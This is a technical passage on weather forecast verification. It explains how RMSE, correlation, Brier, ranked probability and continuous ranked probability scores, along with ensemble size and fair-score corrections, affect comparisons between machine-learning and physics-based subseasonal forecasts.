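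*Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) calls the same effect a double penalty. If a model forecasts a storm in the wrong place, RMSE includes one error where the storm was forecast and another where it occurred. A smooth map with no storm has only the second error. Rasp and colleagues note that the effect is especially strong for rain, which is patchy and has a very skewed distribution.

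Halving every anomaly leaves the correlation unchanged, so uniform damping can't improve it. But if a model cannot place small features correctly, smoothing them out while keeping the broad pattern raises the correlation and lowers the RMSE.

Averaging an ensemble mainly smooths out the features on which its members disagree. In Bonavita and Geer's test of the ECMWF ensemble over the Northern Hemisphere at day 10, the ensemble mean had a correlation above 0.7, against about 0.6 for the unperturbed forecast. Rasp and colleagues found that several data-driven models had lower RMSE than the IFS ensemble mean for the first three to six days, after which the ensemble mean had the lowest error. However, the ensemble mean is not weather that could occur, a point that *The rise of data-driven weather forecasting* (2023) makes about its own best-scoring forecast.

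### One member against an ensemble mean

A simple model shows how large the effect becomes at subseasonal range. In this model, the observed weekly anomaly is the sum of a predictable signal with variance $s$ and noise with variance $1-s$. Each ensemble member contains the same signal plus its own independent noise. For each start date, the members and the truth come from the same distribution, so the ensemble is perfectly reliable in the sense used by Roberts and Vitart (2025) in *Ensemble Reliability and the Signal-to-Noise Paradox in ECMWF Subseasonal Forecasts*.

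Averaging $M$ members leaves the signal intact and divides the variance of their noise by $M$. The expected squared error of the mean is therefore

$$(1-s)\left(1+\frac{1}{M}\right)$$

and its correlation with the outcome is

$$r_M = \frac{s}{\sqrt{s + (1-s)/M}}$$

With $s = 0.1$, so that 10 percent of the variance is predictable, the results are:

| Forecast | Expected squared error | Correlation with outcome | Typical size of anomalies |
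|---|---|---|---|
| Climatology | 1.00 | undefined | 0 |
| One member | 1.80 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Mean of 11 members | 0.98 | 0.23 | 0.43 |
| Mean of 51 members | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| Mean of 101 members | 0.91 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Mean of a very large ensemble | 0.90 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

Every row except climatology describes the same model. Increasing the ensemble from one member to 101 halves the squared error and triples the correlation without any improvement in the physics. With fewer than nine members, the ensemble mean has a larger squared error than climatology, although it contains the whole predictable signal.

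A single run of one model should therefore never be compared with the ensemble mean of another. The Bureau of Meteorology found that single machine-learning runs matched single members but not the nine-member mean, as one would expect if all the models were about equally good. In the example, a nine-member mean would have a correlation of 0.22, against 0.10 for one run. The means of ensembles of different sizes are not comparable either. Going from the 11 members of an IFS hindcast to the 101 of a live forecast would raise the correlation in the example by almost a third.

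Real ensembles are not perfectly reliable. For the winter North Atlantic Oscillation averaged over days 16 to 45, Roberts and Vitart found that the IFS ensemble mean correlated about 1.5 times as strongly with the outcome as with the model's own members, which suggests that the model's signal was too weak. But that result used only the winter forecasts from a set of 80 start dates. In a larger set of 3,120 start dates, run at lower resolution with ten members, the two correlations were about equal for the daily index. The example is therefore a reasonable but inexact guide to the IFS.

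### Networks trained on squared error

The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is the average of all the outcomes that could follow from the present state. A network trained to minimize squared error learns to approximate this average, so a single run can resemble an ensemble mean. If such a network learned the whole signal in the example, its squared error would be 0.90, which is half that of one IFS-like member and 8 percent below that of an 11-member hindcast mean, even though all three forecasts contain the same signal.

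Gneiting, Biegert and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output*, show how differently a score can rate forecasts that contain the same information. They simulated 10,000 outcomes of a skewed weather variable whose distribution depends on a known state. They issued four forecasts from that state: the state itself, and the mean, median and 90th percentile of the distribution. Each is an increasing function of the others, so any one of them determines the rest. The RMSE was 10.00 for the state, 7.58 for the mean, 7.75 for the median and 12.46 for the 90th percentile. The mean had the lowest RMSE, as theory predicts, while the median had the lowest average absolute error.

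GraphCast's developers trained it on squared error over forecasts of up to three days, so its output in week 3 is not the true average of the possible outcomes. It still becomes smoother as the forecast goes on. To find out how much this helps its scores, Bonavita and Geer divide the error into two parts:

$$\text{RMSE}^2 = \text{IE}^2 + \text{NE}^2$$

Information error is how far the forecast misses the size of the true anomaly, measured along the true pattern. Noise error is the part of the forecast unrelated to that pattern. Damping a forecast reduces its noise error but usually raises its information error. From March 2024 to February 2025, GraphCast had a lower RMSE than the ECMWF operational forecast for both upper-air pressure patterns and near-surface temperature. GraphCast also led by about 12 hours on information error for the upper-air patterns. For near-surface temperature, wind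 and sea-level pressure, the ECMWF forecast was as good or better on information error, so much of GraphCast's apparent advantage there came from smoothing. Subseasonal evaluators most often score these surface variables.

The information error can miss improvements that matter to forecast users. In the worked example, one member and the ensemble mean have the same covariance with the outcome, so they have the same information error. Bonavita and Geer found this in the ECMWF ensemble, and their *Separating the signal from the noise* (2026) concludes that averaging does not improve the ability to distinguish between outcomes. Averaging does not improve the model, but users still gain from it. In the example, one member accounts for 1 percent of the variance of the outcome, and the mean of a large ensemble accounts for 10 percent. The measure also has the opposite flaw to RMSE, because exaggerating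 a weak but positively correlated forecast can bring its information error down to zero while the noise grows. It is useful for diagnosing a lead in RMSE, but a poor basis for ranking systems.

A more direct remedy is to convert every model's single forecasts into probabilities by the same method and score the probabilities. *A Practical Probabilistic Benchmark for AI Weather Models* (2024) does this by grouping forecasts started at successive times into an ensemble. GraphCast and another data-driven model, Pangu-Weather, beat the IFS on deterministic scores, and GraphCast's lead grew with time. When all the models were scored on ensembles built this way, they were virtually tied.

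Gneiting and colleagues instead use the same statistical method to fit a probability distribution to each model's past forecasts and outcomes. By their measure, GraphCast kept its lead over ECMWF's high-resolution forecast, so smoothing does not explain all of that lead. Their method needs care at subseasonal range, however, because it fits the distributions to the same cases it scores, and the resulting skill can never fall below zero. With only a few dozen start dates, even a forecast with no real skill would appear to have some.

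Not every data-driven model becomes smoother. *The rise of data-driven weather forecasting* found no significant loss of variability in Pangu-Weather's upper-air pressure patterns as the forecast went on. Smoothing also does not always weaken the large-scale signal. In the Bureau of Meteorology's long test, GraphCast made the MJO much too strong after two weeks. De Burgh-Day and colleagues suggest that GraphCast may have suppressed the small-scale noise and so exaggerated the large-scale pattern. Its correlation remained competitive with single members of the physical model, but its RMSE was higher, so correlation alone would not have revealed the excess strength.

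### What a single value leaves out

A smoothed forecast can be the best single guess and still be of little use for judging risk. In the example, the ideal network's forecasts have a standard deviation of 0.32. If they follow a normal distribution, they reach the warmest fifth of the climatological range about once in 250 weeks, while the real weather reaches it one week in five.

The network's forecast contains some information about risk, but users can extract it only if they know how outcomes are distributed around the forecast. For example, a forecast of 0.3 standard deviations above average corresponds to a 28 percent chance of a week in the warmest fifth, compared with the usual 20 percent. If the distribution is wider in some weeks than in others, users cannot tell from the single value which weeks those are.

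Deterministic scores are a sound way to compare one realistic run with another, or the means of two ensembles of the same size. RMSE is the right score for someone who needs a single number and whose losses grow with the square of the error. Persson regards reduced variability as an advantage for such users but a fault in a forecasting model. Correlation, read together with the size of the anomalies, helps developers see whether a model has the right pattern at the wrong strength. Deterministic scores cannot establish that one ensemble gives better probabilities than another.

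### MJO skill in days

Forecasters usually track the MJO with the Real-time Multivariate MJO index, a pair of numbers that together give its strength and position. To calculate them, forecasters average anomalies of wind at two heights and of outgoing longwave radiation over latitudes 15°S to 15°N, then measure how closely the results match two fixed patterns around the equator. Outgoing longwave radiation, the heat that escapes to space, is low over the tall, cold clouds that bring tropical rain, so it represents the rainfall-related part of the MJO.

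If $(a_1, a_2)$ are the observed values for a given date and $(b_1, b_2)$ the forecast ones, the bivariate correlation at a given lead time is

$$\text{COR} = \frac{\sum_t (a_{1,t}b_{1,t} + a_{2,t}b_{2,t})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_{1,t}^2 + a_{2,t}^2)}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (b_{1,t}^2 + b_{2,t}^2)}}$$

By convention, a forecast has skill while this correlation is above 0.5. *A Physics-Guided AI Cascaded Corrector Model Significantly Extends Madden-Julian Oscillation Prediction Skill* (2025) reports skill as the lead time at which the correlation first falls below that threshold.

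A correlation of 0.5 is a natural threshold for one realistic run because the squared error then equals climatology's. It is not a natural threshold for an ensemble mean, which still beats climatology at a correlation of 0.4 if it is well damped. The threshold also makes the number of days of apparent skill depend on ensemble size. In the signal-and-noise model, one member falls below 0.5 when the predictable share of the variance drops below 50 percent, but the mean of a very large ensemble stays above 0.5 until the share reaches 25 percent. If the predictable share halves every ten days, averaging alone adds ten days of apparent skill.

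In the hindcasts for 2007 to 2011, Schloer and colleagues found that AIFS-SUBS kept the correlation for the rainfall-related part of the index above 0.5 for 33 days, compared with 25 for the IFS. The eight-day gain was statistically significant, as was the improvement in the probabilistic score for this part of the index. Ensemble size is unlikely to explain the gain, because AIFS-SUBS had 10 members and standard IFS hindcasts have 11.

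The result was weaker on the full index, where AIFS-SUBS matched or exceeded the IFS on correlation at all lead times, but its probabilistic score was not significantly different from that of the IFS after day 12. The winds dominate the full index, and the improvement was mainly in the clouds. A claim that AIFS-SUBS predicts the MJO eight days further ahead than the IFS would therefore go well beyond the evidence.

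Even for the rainfall-related part, eight days sounds more impressive than the underlying difference may be. If two correlation curves run roughly parallel, the gap in days is approximately

$$\Delta\tau \approx \frac{\Delta r}{|dr/d\tau|}$$

where $\Delta r$ is the vertical gap between the curves and the denominator is the rate at which they fall. Suppose one model's correlation is 0.04 higher than the other's. Where the curves fall by 0.04 a day, this is worth one day. Where they have flattened and fall by only 0.005 a day, the same gap is worth eight. A sampling error of 0.04 would move the crossing point just as far.

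Correlation curves from limited samples may not fall steadily with lead time. In Roberts and Vitart's 80 start dates, the correlation for the North Atlantic Oscillation rose from about 0.40 at day 20 to 0.46 at day 30. The model's predictions of its own members became less accurate over the same period, so much of the rise is probably due to chance. A skill threshold of 0.45 would have put the end of the model's skill before day 20, even though the correlation was back above 0.45 at day 30.

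Days of skill from different papers may not be comparable. De Burgh-Day and colleagues had to use a version of the index based only on winds because neither of their data-driven models predicts outgoing longwave radiation. The 36 days often quoted for FuXi-S2S are also hard to interpret without the version of the index, the ensemble size and the two correlation curves. The most informative comparison would plot both curves with their uncertainty and give the difference in correlation at fixed lead times, such as days 20 and 30.

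## Probabilistic scores and what they reward

Even an ideal forecast for week 3 leaves almost the whole usual range of weather possible and only shifts the odds. In the signal-and-noise example, a forecast of 0.3 standard deviations above average raises the chance of a week in the warmest fifth from 20 to 28 percent and lowers the chance of one in the coldest fifth to 11 percent. The real forecast is the set of probabilities for all five categories, so a score should judge those probabilities.

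### Proper scores

A score is proper if forecasters get the best expected result by stating what they believe. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, write the condition for a score in which lower is better as

$$S(Q,Q) \le S(P,Q)$$

where $Q$ is the forecaster's true belief, $P$ is the forecast issued, and $S(P,Q)$ is the expected score if outcomes follow $Q$. The score is strictly proper if every forecast other than $Q$ does worse.

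The absolute error $|p-o|$ fails this test. Here $p$ is the stated probability of an event, and $o$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Suppose a forecaster believes that a week has a 30 percent chance of falling in the warmest fifth. The expected absolute error is

$$0.3(1-p) + 0.7p = 0.3 + 0.4p$$

If a forecaster believes an event has a 30 percent chance and is scored on absolute error, forecasting 30 percent gives an expected error of 0.42, while forecasting 0 percent gives only 0.30. *Skill of data based predictions versus dynamical models* (2013) gives the general rule for gaming this score, which is to forecast 1 whenever the believed probability is above one half and 0 otherwise. Three weeks ahead, hardly any category reaches one half, so a forecaster who followed the rule would forecast 0 for nearly every category. Squaring the error removes the incentive, because the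 expected score for forecasting 30 percent falls to 0.21 while the score for 0 percent stays at 0.30.

### The Brier score, RPS and CRPS

The squared version is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier introduced in 1950 for yes-or-no events. Over $N$ forecasts it is

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-o_i)^2$$

The Brier skill score compares a forecast's Brier score with climatology's. The Brier score does not depend on how far the outcome was from the event's threshold. If the event is a week in the warmest fifth, a week just below the threshold and the coldest week on record both count as "no".

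The ranked probability score (RPS) extends the Brier score to $K$ ordered categories. Let $F_k$ be the forecast probability of category $k$ or anything lower, and let $O_k$ be 1 if the observed category is $k$ or lower and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\text{RPS} = \sum_{k=1}^{K}(F_k-O_k)^2, \qquad \text{RPSS} = 1-\frac{\sum \text{RPS}}{\sum \text{RPS}_{\text{clim}}}$$

where the sums in the ranked probability skill score (RPSS) run over all weeks and places, weighted by area. The RPS adds up the Brier scores for all the category boundaries, so probability placed far from the observed category costs more than probability placed next to it. It still ignores differences within a category, such as that between a mildly warm week and record heat. It also needs categories with a natural order. MJO phases have none, so ECMWF's *Evaluation System* scores them with a Brier score summed over the phases.

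The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) does away with categories. For a forecast distribution with cumulative probability $F(x)$ and an observed value $y$,

$$\text{CRPS} = \int \left(F(x)-\mathbf{1}\{y\le x\}\right)^2 dx = E|X-y| - \tfrac{1}{2}E|X-X'|$$

The integral adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold. In the other form, $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from the forecast. The first term is the average distance between a draw and the outcome, and the second reduces the penalty for forecasts with more spread. For a single-valued forecast, the CRPS reduces to the absolute error. The CRPS has the units of the variable, so places with highly variable weather dominate a global average, whereas quintiles put each place on its own scale.

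In their usual form, all three scores treat each place and week separately, so they do not measure how well a forecast predicts the chance that several regions will be hot at once. A power grid operator may care about that most.

### A quintile forecast by hand

Suppose a forecast gives the five categories probabilities of 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25 and 0.30, and the observed week falls in the fourth.

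| Category or lower | Forecast $F_k$ | Climatology | Observed $O_k$ | Forecast's squared error | Climatology's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.0100 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.0625 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.2025 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.0900 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **RPS** | | | | **0.365** | **0.60** |

The skill score for this one case is $1 - 0.365/0.60 = 0.39$. The same forecast can also lose:

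| Observed category | Forecast's RPS | Climatology's RPS | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (coldest) | 1.765 | 1.20 | −0.47 |
| 2 | 0.965 | 0.60 | −0.61 |
| 3 | 0.465 | 0.40 | −0.16 |
| 4 | 0.365 | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| 5 (warmest) | 0.765 | 1.20 | 0.36 |

The forecast scores worse than climatology when the outcome falls in category 3, even though both gave that category a 20 percent probability. The forecast had moved probability from the cold categories to the warm ones, which did not help when the outcome was in the middle.

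If its probabilities are exactly right, this forecast scores worse than climatology 45 percent of the time. Its expected RPS is 0.735, against 0.80 for climatology, which gives a skill score of 0.08. That is close to the debiased IFS's skill scores for temperature in weeks 3 and 4. One good or bad week is therefore almost no evidence of a system's skill.

Evaluators should not average the skill scores of single cases, because the denominator, climatology's RPS, depends on the outcome. In the table it is 0.40 for a middling week and 1.20 for an extreme one, so errors in middling weeks count three times as much. A forecaster with no information could get an average skill score of about 0.04 by always issuing 11, 22, 33, 22 and 11 percent. *Evaluating probability forecasts* (2012) states more generally that the usual skill score against climatology is not proper. Summing the errors before dividing,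 as ECMWF does, largely removes the problem when there are many cases.

Dry places can produce false skill in another way. Suppose half of all weeks at a place have no rain. The two lowest quintile boundaries are then both zero, and under the definition that Guan and colleagues use, no week can fall below them. The uniform reference still assigns a 40 percent probability to rainfall below those boundaries. A forecaster who knew only how often the place was dry would therefore get a skill score of 0.33. Guan and colleagues exclude only places where even the highest boundary is zero. Schloer and colleagues warn that very low rainfall can inflate the relative skill of AIFS-SUBS in parts of the tropics.

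### Reliability and resolution

A probability forecast can be good or bad in two separate ways. It is reliable if events forecast at 30 percent happen 30 percent of the time. It has resolution if events happen more often after some forecasts than after others. If evaluators group the forecasts by stated probability, the Brier score splits into

$$\text{BS} = \underbrace{\sum_j \frac{n_j}{N}(p_j-\bar o_j)^2}_{\text{reliability error}} - \underbrace{\sum_j \frac{n_j}{N}(\bar o_j-\bar o)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\bar o(1-\bar o)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

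where $n_j$ is the number of forecasts with probability $p_j$, $\bar o_j$ is how often the event followed them, and $\bar o$ is its overall frequency. The uncertainty term depends only on the weather. Climatology taken from the test period itself has no reliability error and no resolution, as *Assessment and added value estimation of an ensemble approach* (2015) points out. To beat it, a forecast needs more resolution than reliability error.

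A reliability diagram plots the observed frequency $\bar o_j$ against the stated probability $p_j$. Reliable forecasts lie on the diagonal. Overconfident forecasts form a flatter line, because the event happens less often than stated when the stated probability is high and more often when it is low. A horizontal line means the forecasts do not distinguish one week from another.

In the seasonal tests by Antonio and colleagues, the reliability diagram showed that GenCast-Persisted was overconfident, especially at low probabilities, and less reliable than ECMWF's seasonal model. GenCast-Forced, another version with a realistic representation of ocean variability, was closer to the diagonal than either.

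But a small ensemble can also flatten the line, even when the model is reliable. Spaeth and Roberts (2026), in *Ensemble size effects on conditional reliability estimates*, examined IFS hindcasts of week-4 temperature with ten members and 1,220 start dates. The slope of the line was 0.592 for the warmest third and only 0.128 for the middle third. They calculated that a perfectly reliable ten-member system would have slopes of 0.586 and 0.128, so random error from the small ensemble explains nearly all of the flattening.

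Forecasters also often check an ensemble by comparing its spread with the error of its mean, or by counting how often the truth falls between each pair of neighbouring members. *Are We Misdiagnosing Ensemble Forecast Reliability?* (Dirkson and Buehner, 2025) shows that an ensemble can pass both tests even if its members vary too much from one forecast to the next.

### Retreating towards climatology

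Suppose a forecaster issues the quintile forecast above in half of all weeks and its mirror image in the other half, but the real odds shift only half as far from climatology as forecast. After the warm forecast, the categories, from coldest to warmest, occur 15, 17.5, 20, 22.5 and 25 percent of the time. The RPSS is exactly zero because the reliability error cancels the resolution.

The forecaster now moves every probability halfway back to 20 percent, and the RPSS rises to 0.02. The forecaster knows no more about the weather than before, and anyone could recover the original forecasts by reversing the step. Yet competing subseasonal systems can differ in RPSS by 0.02.

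Before the forecast probabilities were moved toward the climatological 20 percent, temperatures fell in the warmest fifth 25 percent of the time when the forecast was 30 percent, and 15 percent of the time when it was 10 percent. Afterwards, the forecasts were 25 and 15 percent. Both points on the reliability diagram moved sideways onto the diagonal, but their heights, and therefore the resolution, did not change.

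In general, the retreat replaces the forecast probability $p$ with

$$p' = c + \alpha(p-c)$$

where $c$ is the climatological probability. If the forecasts average $c$, the best value of $\alpha$ for a single event is the slope of a straight line fitted to all the forecasts and outcomes, which is 0.5 here. An underconfident system has a slope above 1 and gains by moving away from climatology. If the slope is zero, the best retreat goes all the way to climatology, and the skill score is zero. A positive score on enough new cases is therefore evidence of real information, however much the forecaster has retreated.

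The revised probabilities are more accurate, and users should prefer them. Revising them is not hedging in the traditional meteorological sense, which *On equitable scoring functions and optimal forecasting behaviour* (2026) describes as a difference between a forecaster's judgment and the issued forecast. However, the higher score does not prove that one model captures more of the predictable signal than another.

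Machine-learning systems often learn during training to pull their forecasts towards climatology in this way. Schloer and colleagues trained AIFS-SUBS on a version of the CRPS, which penalizes overconfidence. Guan and colleagues' correction has a blending component that pulls the forecast towards climatology when the weight on the IFS is low, but it can also add new information from recent observations. Tests of the whole component do not separate these two effects.

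*QuantWeather* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a data-driven rainfall model that predicts quintile probabilities directly and is trained partly on the RPS. In 2022, the only year in the main test, the model had far fewer areas of negative skill than the IFS or FuXi-S2S. Moving forecasts towards climatology would also shrink such areas, because it raises negative scores towards zero. The model's positive global score is better evidence that its forecasts contain information beyond climatology, but the size of its lead could still partly reflect better reliability. To check this, an evaluator could fit the same kind of adjustment towards climatology to every system on past cases and then compare the systems on new ones, or report reliability and resolution separately.

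### Terciles, quintiles and extremes

The choice of categories changes the skill score even when the forecast stays the same. The table gives the expected skill of an ideal forecast in the signal-and-noise model, assuming that 10 percent of the variance is predictable, the weather is normally distributed and the ensemble is very large.

| Measure | Skill against climatology |
|---|---|
| Squared error of the ensemble mean | 0.10 |
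| RPSS, three categories (terciles) | 0.060 |
| RPSS, five categories (quintiles) | 0.058 |
| CRPS | 0.051 |
| Brier score, warmest fifth | 0.051 |
| Brier score, warmest twentieth | 0.026 |

A skill score of 0.06 in one paper and 0.03 in another may therefore describe equally good forecasts.

Waghmare and Ziegel note that proper scores can rank two imperfect forecasts differently, even with unlimited data. Suppose model A predicts whether a week will be warm or cold, while model B predicts only whether it will be unusual in either direction. If the event is "warmer than the median", B has no skill, but if the event is "in the warmest twentieth", B could beat A. Chen and colleagues found a small real example when they trained a version of QuantWeather without the RPS. In week 6, the two versions tied over land on RPSS, at 0.048, but the version without the RPS did slightly better on the wettest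 fifth, with a Brier skill score of 0.096 against 0.094. A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

Terciles put more cases in each category than quintiles do, but they group mildly warm weeks with dangerous ones. Quintiles are somewhat closer to the events people prepare for, and extremes are closest but need much more data. In the signal-and-noise model, the ideal forecast's average lead over climatology at a single place reaches twice its standard error after about 350 independent weeks for the warmest fifth, and after about 1,200 weeks, or 23 years, for the warmest twentieth. Pooling many places helps, but neighbouring places add less information because they share the same weather. The GenCast paper defines a Brier skill score for events as rare as temperatures above the 99.9th percentile. Among weekly averages, such an event would occur at a given place about once in 19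 years.

Scoring only the weeks in which a disaster happened rewards forecasts that predict extreme weather too often. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) takes its title from this problem. Guan and colleagues tested week-3 forecasts on 2,435 floods, 88 of them severe, by scoring the predicted probability of rain in the wettest twentieth across a wide box around each flood. Their correction raised the skill of the raw IFS forecasts substantially, while standard debiasing reduced it to near zero. But extreme rain was presumably more common in these boxes than its climatological rate of one week in 20. If it fell on 10 percent of the area, a forecaster who always said "10 percent" would have a skill score of about 0.03, against 0.04 to 0.06 for the raw IFS in weeks 3 and 4.

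Guan and colleagues' test on all weeks from 2016 to 2024 avoids this bias and is better evidence. For extreme heat in week 3, the debiased IFS had a Brier skill score of 0.07, and their correction raised it by 51 percent.

### When a decision needs another measure

Someone making a particular decision may need a different measure. Suppose a city can spend \$25,000 to prepare for a week in the warmest fifth, and loses \$100,000 if such a week comes and it has not prepared. Preparing saves money on average when the probability is above 25 percent, the ratio of cost to loss. If the city has only the climatological probability of 20 percent, it never prepares and loses an average of \$20,000 a week.

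Now give the city reliable forecasts of 30 percent in half of the weeks and 10 percent in the rest. It prepares after the higher forecast, and its average cost falls to \$17,500. With perfect forecasts, it would be \$5,000. Economic value is the share of the possible saving that the forecast delivers:

$$V = \frac{E_{\text{clim}}-E_{\text{forecast}}}{E_{\text{clim}}-E_{\text{perfect}}} = \frac{20{,}000-17{,}500}{20{,}000-5{,}000} = 0.17$$

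The city would prepare every week if preparing cost \$5,000 and never if it cost \$50,000, with or without the forecast. The forecast's value would be zero in both cases, although its Brier skill score would still be 0.06.

Potential economic value measures a forecast's value to a user who acts when the stated probability reaches whatever threshold works best for that forecast. It does not penalize simple overconfidence, because the user can compensate by choosing a different threshold.

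The Brier score is equivalent to the average cost of such decisions over all cost-loss ratios between 0 and 1, weighted equally. Few groups of users have ratios spread so evenly. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) describes a bounded Brier score, which limits the average to a chosen range. An evaluator could use only the low ratios for users who can prepare cheaply against large losses.

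## Ensemble size and fair scores

An ensemble's probability for an event is the fraction of members that predict it, so with few members it depends partly on chance. Suppose the true chance of a week in the warmest fifth is 28 percent, as in the earlier example. An 11-member hindcast can only give probabilities of 0, 9, 18, 27 percent and so on, with a standard error of about 14 percentage points. That is larger than the signal, which is an eight-point shift from the usual 20 percent. With 101 members, the standard error falls to about 4.5 points.

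Probabilistic scores include the error from estimating probabilities by counting a finite number of members, so an ensemble's score depends on its size as well as on the quality of the model.

### What a small ensemble costs

Take a yes-or-no event with true probability $p$, and $M$ members that each predict it independently with that same probability. The share of members predicting the event, $\hat p$, averages $p$ and has variance $p(1-p)/M$. The outcome $o$ also varies around $p$, with variance $p(1-p)$. The two errors are independent, so the expected Brier score is

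$$E(\hat p-o)^2 = p(1-p)+\frac{p(1-p)}{M} = \left(1+\frac{1}{M}\right)p(1-p)$$

A very large ensemble would score $p(1-p)$. Since the RPS and the CRPS are sums of Brier scores, the same factor applies to both, as Ferro, Richardson and Weigel (2008) show in *On the effect of ensemble size*. Climatology's probabilities come from long records and have almost no counting error. If $S$ is the skill that an infinitely large ensemble of the same model would have, the measured skill is therefore

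$$\text{RPSS}_M = 1-\left(1+\frac{1}{M}\right)(1-S) = S-\frac{1-S}{M}$$

| Members | Measured RPSS if $S = 0.10$ | Measured RPSS if $S = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.125 | −0.188 |
| 11 | 0.018 | −0.036 |
| 51 | 0.082 | 0.031 |
| 101 | 0.091 | 0.041 |
| 200 | 0.096 | 0.045 |
| 1,000 | 0.099 | 0.049 |

Each column describes a single model. The first model would show almost no skill if scored on its 11-member hindcasts, but five times as much if scored on its 101-member live forecasts. A reliable ensemble needs more than $(1-S)/S$ members to beat climatology, which means more than nine for the first model and more than 19 for the second.

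Leutbecher reports in *How many ensemble members are desirable?* that this rule held reasonably well for upper-air variables outside the tropics in an ECMWF ensemble of up to 200 members. Going from 50 members to 100 lowers the CRPS by about 1 percent, which is about a tenth more skill for a model with $S = 0.10$. In *The next extended-range configuration for IFS Cycle 48r1*, Vitart, Balmaseda and colleagues (2022) compared 51 and 101 members of the same model, using forecasts from the first of each month between 1989 and 2016. The larger ensemble had a significantly higher CRPS skill score for all 20 variables in each of the first four weeks.

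The effect of ensemble size can be as large as the differences evaluators are trying to measure. In ECMWF's live competition, Schloer and colleagues entered a 200-member version of AIFS-SUBS and compared it with what they describe as a 51-member IFS ensemble, using the ordinary RPSS. If both ensembles were reliable and equally good, AIFS-SUBS would still score about 0.013 to 0.014 higher because of its size. Their hindcast test did not have this problem, because both models had about the same number of members and were scored with the fair CRPS.

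### Correcting the score for ensemble size

An ensemble made of $M$ random draws from climatology has no skill, yet its expected RPSS is $-1/M$. In 2005 Müller and colleagues proposed using such a random ensemble, with as many members as the forecast, as the reference. Climatology then carries the same handicap as the forecast, and the result is the debiased RPSS. Müller and colleagues estimated the handicap by repeated random sampling. Weigel, Liniger and Appenzeller (2007), in *The discrete Brier and ranked probability skill scores*, replaced the sampling with a formula:

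$$\text{RPSS}_D = 1-\frac{\text{RPS}}{\text{RPS}_{\text{clim}}+D}, \qquad D=\frac{1}{M}\,\text{RPS}_{\text{clim}}$$

The simple expression for $D$ comes from Tippett (2008), *Comment on “The Discrete Brier and Ranked Probability Skill Scores”*. For quintiles, climatology's expected RPS is 0.80, so $D$ is 0.073 for 11 members. With 11 members, the first model in the table would have an RPS of 0.785 and a debiased RPSS of $1-0.785/0.873 = 0.10$, the correct value.

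The debiased RPSS correctly estimates the large-ensemble score only for reliable ensembles. Members of an overconfident ensemble agree too much, so extra members would improve the score only a little, but the formula corrects it by as much as it would for a reliable ensemble. In an extreme case, ten members are always identical and have an RPSS of −0.05. Adding more identical members would leave the score at −0.05, but the debiased RPSS is 0.045, so a forecast worse than climatology appears to beat it. Tippett simulated a million forecasts for each of several less extreme cases. For very overconfident ensembles, the debiased score was further from the true large-ensemble value than the uncorrected score was. For underconfident ensembles, the debiased score was slightly too low.

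A more general correction estimates the counting error from how much the members actually disagree. Ferro and colleagues show that the expected CRPS of an $M$-member ensemble is

$$\text{CRPS}_M = \text{CRPS}_\infty+\frac{E|X-X'|}{2M}$$

where $X$ and $X'$ are two different members. The extra term does not involve the observations at all. Subtracting an estimate of it gives the fair CRPS:

$$\text{fCRPS} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j}|x_j-y| - \frac{1}{2M(M-1)}\sum_{j}\sum_{k}|x_j-x_k|$$

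The ordinary CRPS divides the sum of distances between members by $2M^2$, where the fair CRPS divides by $2M(M-1)$. The ordinary score averages over all $M^2$ pairs, including each member paired with itself at distance zero, which makes the members look closer together than they are. Suppose three members forecast 1, 2 and 6 °C and the outcome is 3 °C. Their average distance from the outcome is 2 °C, and the distances between members, counted in both directions, add up to 20 °C. The ordinary CRPS is $2-20/18 = 0.89$ °C and the fair CRPS is $2-20/12 = 0.33$ °C. Similar adjustments exist for the Brier score and the RPS.

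Ferro's *Fair scores for ensemble forecasts* (2014) defines a score as fair if its expected value is best when the members come from the same distribution as the outcome. Ordinary scores are not fair, even though they are proper for stated probabilities. Suppose an event has a 25 percent chance and the ensemble has one member. A member that predicts the event at random a quarter of the time has an expected Brier score of 0.375, which is worse than the 0.25 for a member that never predicts it. With the ordinary CRPS and normally distributed weather, a two-member ensemble gets its best expected score when its members come from a distribution only 38 percent as wide as the real one. The best width is 63 percent with four members and 79 percent with eight. A developer who tuned a small ensemble on the ordinary CRPS would therefore make it overconfident.

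A useful fair score needs at least two members, because spread can't be estimated from one. The Bureau of Meteorology therefore could not have computed a fair probabilistic score for the single runs of GraphCast and FourCastNetV2 in its tests. Leutbecher tested how well changes in fair scores with two to eight members predict the change in CRPS for a 50-member ensemble, and concludes that scientists could use fewer than ten members in most development work.

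The RMSE of an ensemble mean can be corrected for ensemble size in a similar way. *Sonny-ENS* (2026), which describes a data-driven weather ensemble, scores probabilities with the fair CRPS and subtracts the members' variance divided by the number of members, $M$, from the squared error of the mean.

### Comparing models and comparing forecasts

Whether to correct for ensemble size depends on the claim being tested. To claim that one model captures more of the predictable signal than another, the evaluator should use a fair score. *Evaluating ensemble forecasts by the Ignorance score* (2014) recommends a correction when ensembles differ in size or when the underlying distribution is the object of interest. To claim that one forecasting service gives users better probabilities, the evaluator should score the probabilities that users receive, at full ensemble size and without correction. Tippett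 writes that the dependence on size "is not a problem when comparing forecast quality". *Ensemble forecasts*, in the documentation for the scoringrules software library, leaves the correction out by default for a similar reason, which is that decision-makers have only the ensemble members and don't know the underlying distribution.

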